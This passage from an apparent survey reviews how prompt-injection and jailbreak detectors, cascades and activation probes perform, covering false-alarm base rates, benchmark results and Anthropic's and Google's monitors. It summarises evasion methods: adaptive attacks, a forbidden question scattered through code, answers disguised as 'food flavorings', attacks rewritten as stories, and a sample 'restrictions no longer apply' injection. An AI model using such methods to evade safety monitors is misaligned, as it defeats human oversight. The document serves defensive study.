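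The same detector had a precision of 0.893 when one input in ten was an attack, 0.431 at one in a hundred, and 0.070 at one in a thousand. Precision fell because attacks were rarer, while the ratio of the detector's true-positive rate to its false-positive rate stayed at about 75. At one in ten, harmless inputs are 9 times as common as attacks, so the ratio is 9 × 0.893 / 0.107. At one in a thousand, it is 999 × 0.070 / 0.930.

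Shire and Kim measured a false positive rate of about 1.3% at their tuned threshold, which implies a true positive rate of roughly 98%. At a million requests a day, those rates give the following numbers.

| Share of requests that are attacks | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 98,000 | 11,700 | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,800 | 12,870 | 43% |
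| 1 in 1,000 | 980 | 12,987 | 7% |

In the last row, the service raises almost 14,000 alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 145 analysts working eight-hour days, and they would spend 93% of their time on harmless requests. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

If a company let the software block every flagged request without analyst review, it would refuse 13,000 harmless customer requests a day, one for each false alarm.

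The figure of one in a thousand is an assumption, since Shire and Kim didn't measure real traffic. A company can still estimate its workload without knowing the true figure, because when attacks are rare, their exact rate barely affects the number of false alarms. If only one request in 100,000 were an attack, this detector would still raise about 13,000 false alarms a day, along with ten real ones. Running a detector silently on a week of ordinary traffic would give a good idea of how many false alarms to expect.

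### Harmless requests about security

The 1.3% applies to a mix of mostly ordinary prompts. Shire and Kim also tested 872 harmless prompts from public collections, chosen because they discussed subjects such as security, system prompts and how models behave. Their best detector flagged 31% of these at a threshold of 0.5. The simplest of the three trained detectors, which mostly counts words and word pairs, gave a score of 0.85 to a harmless request for help writing a system prompt that would resist manipulation.

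Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult subjects, so the 31% false-alarm rate is far above what most services would see overall. Still, if 1% of a million daily requests were of this kind, they would add about 3,000 false alarms a day. A company that sells security software would receive many more such requests.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because most of the harmless prompts that the detector wrongly flags score close to 1. On a larger set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, it scored 32% at 0.9 or higher and 63% at 0.1 or lower, with few in between. The researchers tried every threshold, and among those that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest false positive rate on the 872 public prompts averaged 23%.

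They also retrained the detector with 419 extra examples of harmless text about security. Its false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on 600 test prompts that they had written themselves in a similar style. On prompts from public collections, it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%, so a developer who tested only on the first set would have wrongly concluded that the problem was fixed.

The mix of harmless cases also affects the precision of detectors that review everything an agent did during a task, according to *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026). One such detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of cases, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. With a mixture of the two, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each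 attack it caught. Precision figures are therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless cases.

### Detectors inside an agent

Most of the text an agent reads comes from its tools and looks nothing like a typed request. It may be a list of transactions, a calendar entry or a one-line confirmation. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 detectors and two judges on this kind of text.

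Liu used two existing test environments. AgentDojo simulates office, travel, banking and chat tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both supply the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these sequences without any language model or attack and saved the tools' outputs, which were therefore certain to be harmless. Liu then planted instructions in places an attacker could control, such as event descriptions and product names, ran the same sequences again, and counted any output that changed as an attack.

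The study also included BIPIA, an older benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and code. In the table below, the two clean-output columns use each detector's default threshold, and the last three use whatever threshold gave a 1% false positive rate on that test.

| Detector | Clean AgentDojo outputs flagged | Clean AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
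|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any output the task depends on, so false alarms add up. ProtectAI v2 flagged less than a third of the clean outputs, but that was enough to block more than two-thirds of the tasks. In one banking task, PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a tool output that said only that the password had been updated.

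Testing a detector on ordinary prose doesn't show how often it will raise false alarms on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 67% of the clean τ-bench outputs. A detector that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark usually did so on the other too, so a company could learn a good deal from a quick test on its own tools' outputs.

The two judges, which used 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, caught between 54% and 78% of attacks in the agent benchmarks at a 1% false positive rate. The best classifiers did better with models a small fraction of that size.

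Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, both built for material that agents read, look good enough to use, but the tests are too small to confirm the false positive rates that a busy service needs. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent examples, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 clean AgentDojo outputs, so its true rate could be almost 0.9%, or nearly 9,000 false alarms per million clean outputs. On τ-bench, it flagged 0.7% of 1,533 clean outputs. Liu also chose each threshold for a 1% false positive rate using the same harmless examples as the test, which favors the detectors because a company has to choose its threshold in advance.

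### Why results change from test to test

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA but 13th of the 15 detectors on AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data. The attack strings in Liu's BIPIA test weren't among them, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables. The high score therefore shows that PIGuard can detect attacks similar to those it was trained on.

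Training on an attack's wording did not by itself help PIGuard detect it. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. It caught 52% of the outputs with an instruction it had seen and 56% of those with one it hadn't. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no attack strings from either in its training data. Its developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool outputs. The form of the training text seems to matter more than the particular attacks in it.

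Formatting alone can also change the results. When Liu removed the HTML and other markup from harmless software documentation, PIGuard's false positive rate on it fell from 25% to 6%. Detection rates also vary with the attacker's goal. In BIPIA, some hidden instructions only ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. Among the approaches other than PIGuard whose results Liu broke down by goal, the best caught 39% of these instructions and the rest caught at most 20%.

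Lan and colleagues reported much lower figures than Liu's. On 47,611 examples, with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 caught 0.9% and 1.2% of attacks. The lower rate is no better than flagging 1% of inputs at random. The GPT-5.5 judge caught 8.4%, and Jev, a commercial model designed to give reliable probabilities, caught 12.5%.

Liu found that the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 69% of AgentDojo attacks at the same 1% false positive rate. The difference from Lan and colleagues' result comes largely from the test material. About 86% of their attacks came from BIPIA, on which the detector also did poorly in Liu's test, catching 10%. Almost all their harmless examples came from PIDS-Bench, which includes prompts chosen because they resemble attacks. Keeping false alarms at 1% on such prompts requires a higher threshold, so the detector misses more attacks.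 Neither figure is a general measure of Prompt Guard 2's performance.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, also found that the best detector depended on the test. Larger language-based classifiers did best in several settings, but a simple classifier based on word patterns was competitive on harmless prompts that looked like attacks. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports that, on documents retrieved to answer users' questions, a ProtectAI classifier caught 89% of attacks and flagged 7% of harmless texts, while Meta's earlier Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90% but flagged 69%. The paper explains that a detector without the user's question can't distinguish an ordinary how-to guide from an injected instruction, since both consist of commands.

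Giving a detector the user's request can increase false alarms, even though the added context should help. One detector in Liu's study, Sheltron, has an input slot for the user's goal, although its documentation doesn't describe this use. When Liu filled the slot, the share of clean τ-bench outputs that Sheltron flagged rose from 4% to 70%.

### Long documents

An injected sentence is a tiny part of a 30-page paper. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on scientific papers, résumés, code changes and email threads, ranging from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. They created 100 artificial documents for each of the four tasks and repeated the tests on real documents.

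Most of the detectors either missed too many attacks or flagged too many clean documents. On the artificial documents, one missed every attack and raised no false alarms, while another flagged every document. Prompt Guard 2 missed at most 5% of attacks but flagged between 41% and 95% of clean documents, depending on the task. Among the detectors that caught a useful share of attacks, PIShield, which examines a language model's internal values, raised the fewest false alarms. It flagged no clean documents but missed 13% of attacks in code and 85% in email threads.

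Liu and colleagues split documents into short segments and checked each one. Shorter segments reduced missed attacks but increased false alarms, partly because each additional segment is another chance for a false alarm. For example, a document of 20,000 tokens contains about 40 segments of 512 tokens. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of segments, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean document is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%.

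### Sending doubtful cases to a slower check

A fast classifier can allow the inputs it labels safe, block those it labels dangerous, and send the rest to a person or a judge model, so a company doesn't have to rely on one detector for every decision.

The simplest version sends only flagged inputs to the slower check. In the example with a million requests and 1,000 attacks, the classifier would pass on about 14,000. If the judge performed like the one in Lan and colleagues' study at its default threshold, it would catch 83% of the attacks it saw and wrongly flag 13% of the harmless inputs. About 2,500 alarms would remain, and 32% of them would be real, up from 7%. Only 1.4% of requests would have to wait for the judge, but it would wrongly clear about 170 attacks that the classifier had caught.

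This estimate combines figures from two test sets and assumes that the two systems make unrelated mistakes. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a judge is also likely to flag harmless text that a classifier flags as an attack.

Rechecking flagged inputs can't catch attacks that the classifier has let through. To catch those, the company has to send the judge some inputs that the classifier labels safe, starting with those labeled with the least confidence. Lan and colleagues tested this by sending a growing share of the uncertain cases to their judge. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, every version of the system had to send the judge more than 91.8% of all inputs. At that level, the versions also wrongly blocked between 41% and 46% of harmless inputs, and an average decision took over 3.7 seconds, nearly as long as using the judge for everything.

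The missed attacks were hard to find because the classifier was sure they were harmless. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave the attacks it missed an average score of about 0.01. Developers can correct overconfident scores through calibration, which aims to make a score of 0.9 mean that about 90% of such texts are attacks. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw output z by a constant T before turning it into a probability:

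p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

With T = 5, for instance, a score of 0.01 becomes about 0.29. The scores become less extreme, but the texts keep the same ranking, and scores below 0.5 stay below 0.5. In the study, calibration didn't change which inputs the system deferred first.

The 91.8% figure doesn't apply directly to ordinary traffic, because 88% of the test inputs were attacks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 93% of these at its default threshold, so catching nearly all of them meant deferring at least four-fifths of the inputs, before counting any harmless ones. In real traffic, most deferred inputs would be harmless, and their number would depend on how many scored similarly to the missed attacks. Lan and colleagues also set the judge's threshold to miss as few attacks as possible, and it flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs in the data they used to set it. A more balanced judge would block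 fewer customers but might not meet the 1% target.

Human reviewers are scarcer than judges. If a service sent 1% of a million daily requests to reviewers, and each request took a minute to review, the reviewers would have about 167 hours of work every day. Customers would also have to wait for an answer. Human review makes more sense for rare and serious actions, such as a payment to a new account, than for every doubtful piece of text.

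### Attackers who know the defense

All these tests used fixed collections of attacks. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner beat ten image detectors with attacks designed to evade them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did much the same for language models, testing 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the papers that introduced those defenses had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

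The researchers adapted their attacks to each of the 12 defenses and allowed themselves plenty of computing power. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

Four of the defenses were detectors separate from the model. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the detectors couldn't have flagged many of the successful attacks without also flagging many more harmless texts. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated attack succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

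These success rates don't estimate what an ordinary criminal would achieve. The researchers tested whether each defense could be broken at all and deliberately didn't measure how difficult it was. Their automated attacks on the detectors also received more feedback than many real services would give an outsider.

### When an imperfect detector still helps

Supporters of these tools can reply that a detector is useful even if some attackers get past it, because it can make attacks take more effort and its alarms can serve as evidence in an investigation. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They call detectors "useful—but limited" because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks.

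*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether detectors catch only clumsy attacks that would have failed anyway, by running both caught and missed attacks on language models. For two detectors in production use, the missed attacks succeeded 39% to 44% of the time and the caught ones 37% to 46%. The detectors therefore weren't especially good at catching the attacks that worked, and they missed between 53% and 68% of them. They still stopped the remaining third to half, which may be worth having if false alarms cause little disruption.

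How much a detector hinders an attacker depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If the detector catches 70% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker needs 3.3 attempts on average to get through and has a 97% chance of succeeding within ten. The detector is a serious obstacle if the company closes the account after the first alarm, but a trivial one if the attacker can send another email.

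Many of the detectors are also free to download, so an attacker who knows which one a company uses can test messages on a private copy and send only one that gets through. Attackers can use a substitute image classifier in the same way. A single message may be enough for an attack to succeed, as it was in EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

A detector's alarms are more useful as evidence, provided someone combines them with other information. An alarm from the detector in PIDS-Bench multiplies the odds that a request is an attack by 75, so a prior probability of one in a thousand rises to about one in fourteen. That is too weak to justify banning a customer, but a second, independent alarm from the same account would raise the probability to about 85%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an older paper on conventional systems, starts from the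 same dilemma, that acting on every alarm costs too much and ignoring alarms makes the system useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond.

Repeated alarms are often not independent, though. Someone who writes about computer security may trigger the detector every day for the same harmless reason. A different kind of evidence is more useful than another alarm. In the email example, the detector might flag a stranger's message, and a minute later the assistant might try to forward a document to an address the company has never used. Each event happens many times a day for innocent reasons, but the two together would justify holding the document until the employee confirms the request, which takes a few seconds and doesn't require an analyst.

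## Monitors that read a model's internal activity

A company that runs its own language model can check the model's internal activity, as well as the text, for signs of attack. As the model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers that represent what it has read so far, and the company can inspect these before the model answers. Conventional intrusion detection has no equivalent, because a web server doesn't represent what a request means. Anthropic and Google have both built such monitors for models that the public uses. The monitors take very little computation and catch most known attacks, but they can wrongly flag a prompt as an attack because its topic is sensitive.

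### How a probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, its activations, which the model uses to compute the next layer and then normally discards. Texts with similar meanings tend to produce similar activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers while the model runs, and the simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

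score = σ(w · h + c).

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and c is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant c is added to this product, and the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. In an invented example with three activations instead of thousands, h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, 2) and c = −3. The total is 3 − 0.5 + 1 − 3 = 0.5, and the score is about 0.62.

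To find w and c, a developer runs prompts labeled harmful or harmless through the model and saves the activations. Software then adjusts w and c in small steps, leaving the model unchanged, until harmful prompts score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0.

A probe adds little computation because the model has already computed h. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters on the same token takes about 8 billion operations, over 20,000 times as many.

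### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic first guarded Claude with separate language models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permitted explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbade helping someone acquire restricted ones. A language model wrote training examples for each category, and the team added translated, paraphrased and disguised versions. They trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. The answer classifier updates its score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

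The team then offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a domain. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, this prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it.

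A version retuned to cover only chemical weapons blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's January 2026 summary, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, reports that bug bounty participants found one universal jailbreak against the first-generation classifiers.

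Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could get past the check on prompts by scattering a forbidden question through a long piece of code and having Claude reassemble it. They could also have Claude disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The classifier that checked answers did not receive the prompt, so it could not identify what the phrase stood for.

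Such disguises also make the model less capable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, two of these attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% and 49% respectively. The gap between the two results worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

The successor judges each answer together with its prompt. When Anthropic first tried this with one classifier on all traffic, attackers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt, but computation rose by half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a two-stage cascade. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a stronger classifier, built from a small Claude model, also examines the exchange. The system then combines their raw outputs, before applying σ, with weights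 of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to classify an answer before it is finished. A harmful answer often opens with a harmless introduction, so a probe trained to flag every token of it would learn to flag ordinary introductions too. The team therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its output over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word couldn't stop an answer.

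The saving from a cascade is easy to calculate. If the first check costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first sends on a share e of the exchanges, then

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂.

The table shows compute relative to the strong classifier, which is set at 1. The middle row is a cascade Anthropic built earlier, whose first check was a language model about a third the size of the second.

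| System | First check | Share sent on | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier on everything | None | 100% | 1.000 |
| Small classifier first | 0.333 | 10% | 0.433 |
| Probe first | About 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 |

Replacing the small classifier with a probe cuts the cascade's compute by a factor of 7.9 (0.433 / 0.055), in line with the roughly eightfold saving in the paper. The first check used 77% of the compute in the earlier cascade, so a lighter second stage would have saved little. According to Anthropic, the new system adds about 1% extra compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

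The system can tolerate many false alarms from the first check, because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal. The team ran the system silently on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. Out of every million queries, the first check flagged 55,000, and the system would have refused 500 (0.05%), some of which may have been real attacks. The earlier cascade had a slightly lower refusal rate, 0.036%, and the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

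### How much safer the successor is

With its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe alone let attacks succeed in roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier attack campaigns. It did almost as well as the strong classifier. Combining the two worked better than either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes.

People then made about 198,000 attempts to attack the complete system, over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which the paper defines as an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight.

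Cunningham and colleagues call this their most robust system, with 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for the earlier cascade and 0.019 for the first generation. But the evidence that it is safer is much weaker than the evidence that it uses less compute, because its rate is based on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the earlier cascade's rate, that many attempts would have turned up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is unsurprising even if nothing had improved. At the first generation's rate, the average would be 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%.

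Attackers outside the bounty program have also done better than those in it. Experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack set off many alarms while searching for them, so the institute suggests monitoring groups of requests as well as single ones, much as Blacklight did for images.

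In July 2026, Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model with a new classifier that blocks one reported jailbreak technique more than 99% of the time, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers a technique Anthropic already knew about, and attackers can try others.

Ordinary software bugs can also make a good classifier ineffective. In the 2025 bounty, one apparent universal jailbreak worked only because the surrounding software kept sending up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

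### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to separate from harmless ones because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes read the model's internal activity only on the user's input, at one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

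Very long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple linear probe averages its output over all the tokens, and some test prompts had more than 900,000. For illustration, if 50 attack tokens in a 900,000-token prompt each scored +10 and the rest each scored −1, the average would be about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

One remedy is to keep only the highest score, but every extra token then adds another chance of a false alarm, as with documents checked in segments. One probe of this type flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. As a compromise, the team chose a probe that computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. They could train it on short prompts alone, whereas training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The table compares this probe with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge.

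| Test | Simple linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
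| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe roughly matches the judge on several tests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But it still flags 7,000 ordinary prompts per million, which is too many for a system that refuses every flagged prompt.

Google's cascade therefore sends only the prompts with uncertain scores to a language model. Like the cascade that Lan and colleagues tested, it misses attacks that the first check confidently passes. One version made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. In this comparison, a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack, and the margins of uncertainty are wide.

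The last row of the table shows the biggest remaining failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack once, as part of a story, without any feedback from the probe, and the probe missed over 40% of the rewritten attacks. An attacker who could keep trying would presumably do better. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to stop adaptive attacks. Their findings nevertheless shaped the probes Google has put into its public Gemini products.

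### When the threshold meets real users

Both companies tested their monitors on prompts from real users. Academic studies often choose a threshold using curated prompts, which are tidy questions and instructions that researchers have collected for training models. The November study *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured how such a threshold performs in ordinary use. It tested four detectors that read a model's internals, using four open models and twelve families of jailbreak.

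Researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of 200 curated prompts, then ran it on harmless prompts that people had typed into real chatbots. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored examples. Its false positive rate rose from 5% to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance alone could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but most results were higher.

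The curated prompts scored lower than real ones, so the threshold ended up too low. For MTK and the linear probe, this may be partly because some of their examples of harmless text also came from the same curated collection.

A company can reset the threshold using real prompts, but the detector then catches fewer attacks. The linear probe's results show how many fewer.

| Model | False positives on real prompts, curated threshold | Attacks caught, curated threshold | Attacks caught, threshold reset to 5% | Attacks caught, threshold reset to 1% |
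|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

When attacks are rare, even a 1% false positive rate would overwhelm a busy service with false alarms, as the base-rate calculation for text detectors showed. Reporting only the third column would give a very misleading picture of the probe.

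The study takes its name from AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Researchers like this measure because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but for the same reason, a high AUROC can hide failures. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.94 for one family of attacks but caught only 11% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4%. At a rate of 7.6%, it caught them all. Most of the attacks scored just below the threshold for the 5.4% rate, higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the few that determine where the threshold has to be.

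Adding examples of a missed attack to the detector's reference set can improve detection of that attack but weaken detection of others. On Llama-3, MTK went from catching 0.2% of the same family to catching all of it, while its average detection rate on the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, adding examples worsened detection of that family and the others. Tehabsim and colleagues tested small, fairly old models and did not use adaptive attacks.

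### Requests outside an agent's purpose

Many companies build an agent for one narrow job, so a monitor can look for something more specific than general harm. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for requests that conflict with the agent's stated purpose.

One of their test agents answers questions about recipes and has instructions to refuse everything else. To prepare the detector, they wrote 30 pairs of questions, each with one that the agent should refuse, such as why people should recycle, and one that it should answer, such as how to make a cake. At each layer, they averaged the activations for the two groups and subtracted one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction that points from permitted requests toward forbidden ones. For a new request with activations h, the score at that layer is

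s = (h · v) / ‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. PVDetector combines the scores from the layers that separate the two groups best, and it raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. It needs no examples of attacks. When the team converted the directions back into words, they got "sorry", "cannot", "irrelevant" and "outside".

The method works because an attack can change what a model does without removing all signs of the conflict from its activations. A user might tell the recipe agent that its mission is over and its restrictions no longer apply, then ask about recycling. The agent may well answer, but its activations still differ from those produced by a question about cake. On three models and five kinds of attack, PVDetector missed at most 0.33% of attacks and flagged between 0.3% and 2.7% of harmless questions, taking about 0.11 seconds per query. Prompt Guard 2, one of the text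 detectors in the earlier tests, missed up to 98.7% of one kind of attack on the same agent.

However, the test was easier than real use would be. The team first ran the questions without an attack and kept only the permitted ones that the agent answered and the forbidden ones that it refused. This removed the borderline cases, in which the agent was less reliable at applying its rules.

The detector also suits some agents better than others. A question about recycling is outside a recipe agent's purpose, but in the earlier example of an email with a hidden instruction, the assistant's job includes forwarding mail, so an instruction to forward one more message may not conflict with its purpose. The team did test a finer rule, with an agent that may read data from a factory's production line but not change it. In that test, PVDetector missed no attacks and wrongly flagged 3.7% of permitted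 requests.

Each agent probably needs its own set of pairs. When Wang and colleagues used directions from a travel-planning agent to guard the recipe agent on Llama 3.1, PVDetector missed 27% of one kind of attack. They also tried an adaptive attack on 50 questions, using software to search for text that would both persuade the agent and lower the score. PVDetector caught every attempt. This is encouraging, but the test used one search method and a small sample, and several image detectors passed their designers' own adaptive tests before others defeated them.

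### Topic or attack

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data. If the harmful examples are about malware and the harmless ones about gardening, it can score perfectly just by recognizing the topic. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested for this with pairs of requests on the same topic and in similar wording, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, one request might be to deploy a piece of malware and the other to analyze it after a break-in.

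Schwarz trained probes for five models on standard collections of harmful and harmless requests. On broad test data, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.996. On the main set of 70 pairs, it fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. With thresholds carried over from the broad data, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

The probes picked up some signal of harm, scoring the harmful request above its harmless counterpart in 83% to 93% of pairs, but that doesn't ensure that one threshold will work across all pairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying malware scores 0.9 and analyzing it 0.8, while writing a phishing email scores 0.6 and training staff to spot one 0.5. Any threshold low enough to stop the phishing email would also block the malware analyst. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs, the false-positive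 and false-negative rates on the rest averaged 23% to 33%.

Better training data helps. On the three models where Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs, the probes recovered the distinction, so the activations contain the necessary information. But the same probes had blocked few requests in XSTest, a standard collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

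A probe can also make the opposite error, recognizing only harmful prompts like those it was trained on. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe on a Gemma model correctly classified 99.4% of prompts similar to its training data, but only 1.2% of the harmful prompts in one unfamiliar collection and none in another.

Users notice false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026, the question "What is protein?" was enough for Claude Fable 5's filters to switch the user to a weaker model. The same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. As with distillation, whether a request is acceptable sometimes depends on who is asking. The activations can't show whether someone who asks about a piece of malware has permission to test it on a particular network.

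### Updates to the model

A probe's weights fit one version of a model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, changed the models in ways companies routinely do, and ran the old probes on the new versions. Storing a model's numbers less precisely, which saves memory, sharply reduced a probe's AUROC in at most about 3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for personal information degraded most, and those that distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sounded unsafe degraded least.

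Fine-tuning seems to move the relevant information within the activations without erasing it. In a repair test, Duan restored all 111 damaged probes by realigning the new activations with the old ones, without newly labeled examples. The repair takes little effort, but operators may not notice that it's needed, because an outdated probe still produces a score for every prompt.

### Who can use a probe

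Reading activations requires control of the running model. A company that hosts an open model can build its own probe, but attackers can download the same model and practice on it, as they can with a text detector. Anthropic may be right in arguing that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output, but Tehabsim and colleagues cite research in which attackers who knew about such monitors shaped a model's activations to evade them. One of the ten image detectors that Carlini and Wagner beat in 2017 also read a classifier's inner layers.

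A company that rents a model through an API usually receives only text, not the model's internal activity, so it has to rely on the provider to run a probe, update it and choose a threshold. A threshold chosen for the provider's overall traffic may not suit a hospital or a security firm, whose ordinary questions are about dangerous subjects.

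## Two attacks on AI assistants and the monitoring of agents' actions

The detectors described so far look for attacks in what a model reads or computes. If they miss one, the next chance to detect it comes when the assistant starts to act. Designers of conventional intrusion detection assume that an alarm at that stage comes in time, because an intruder usually has to search a network before finding anything worth taking. An AI assistant already has access to its user's mail and files, so it can find and send out data within a single answer. Researchers have shown how little time this leaves by attacking two commercial products, Microsoft 365 Copilot and an agent called Manus.

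### EchoLeak

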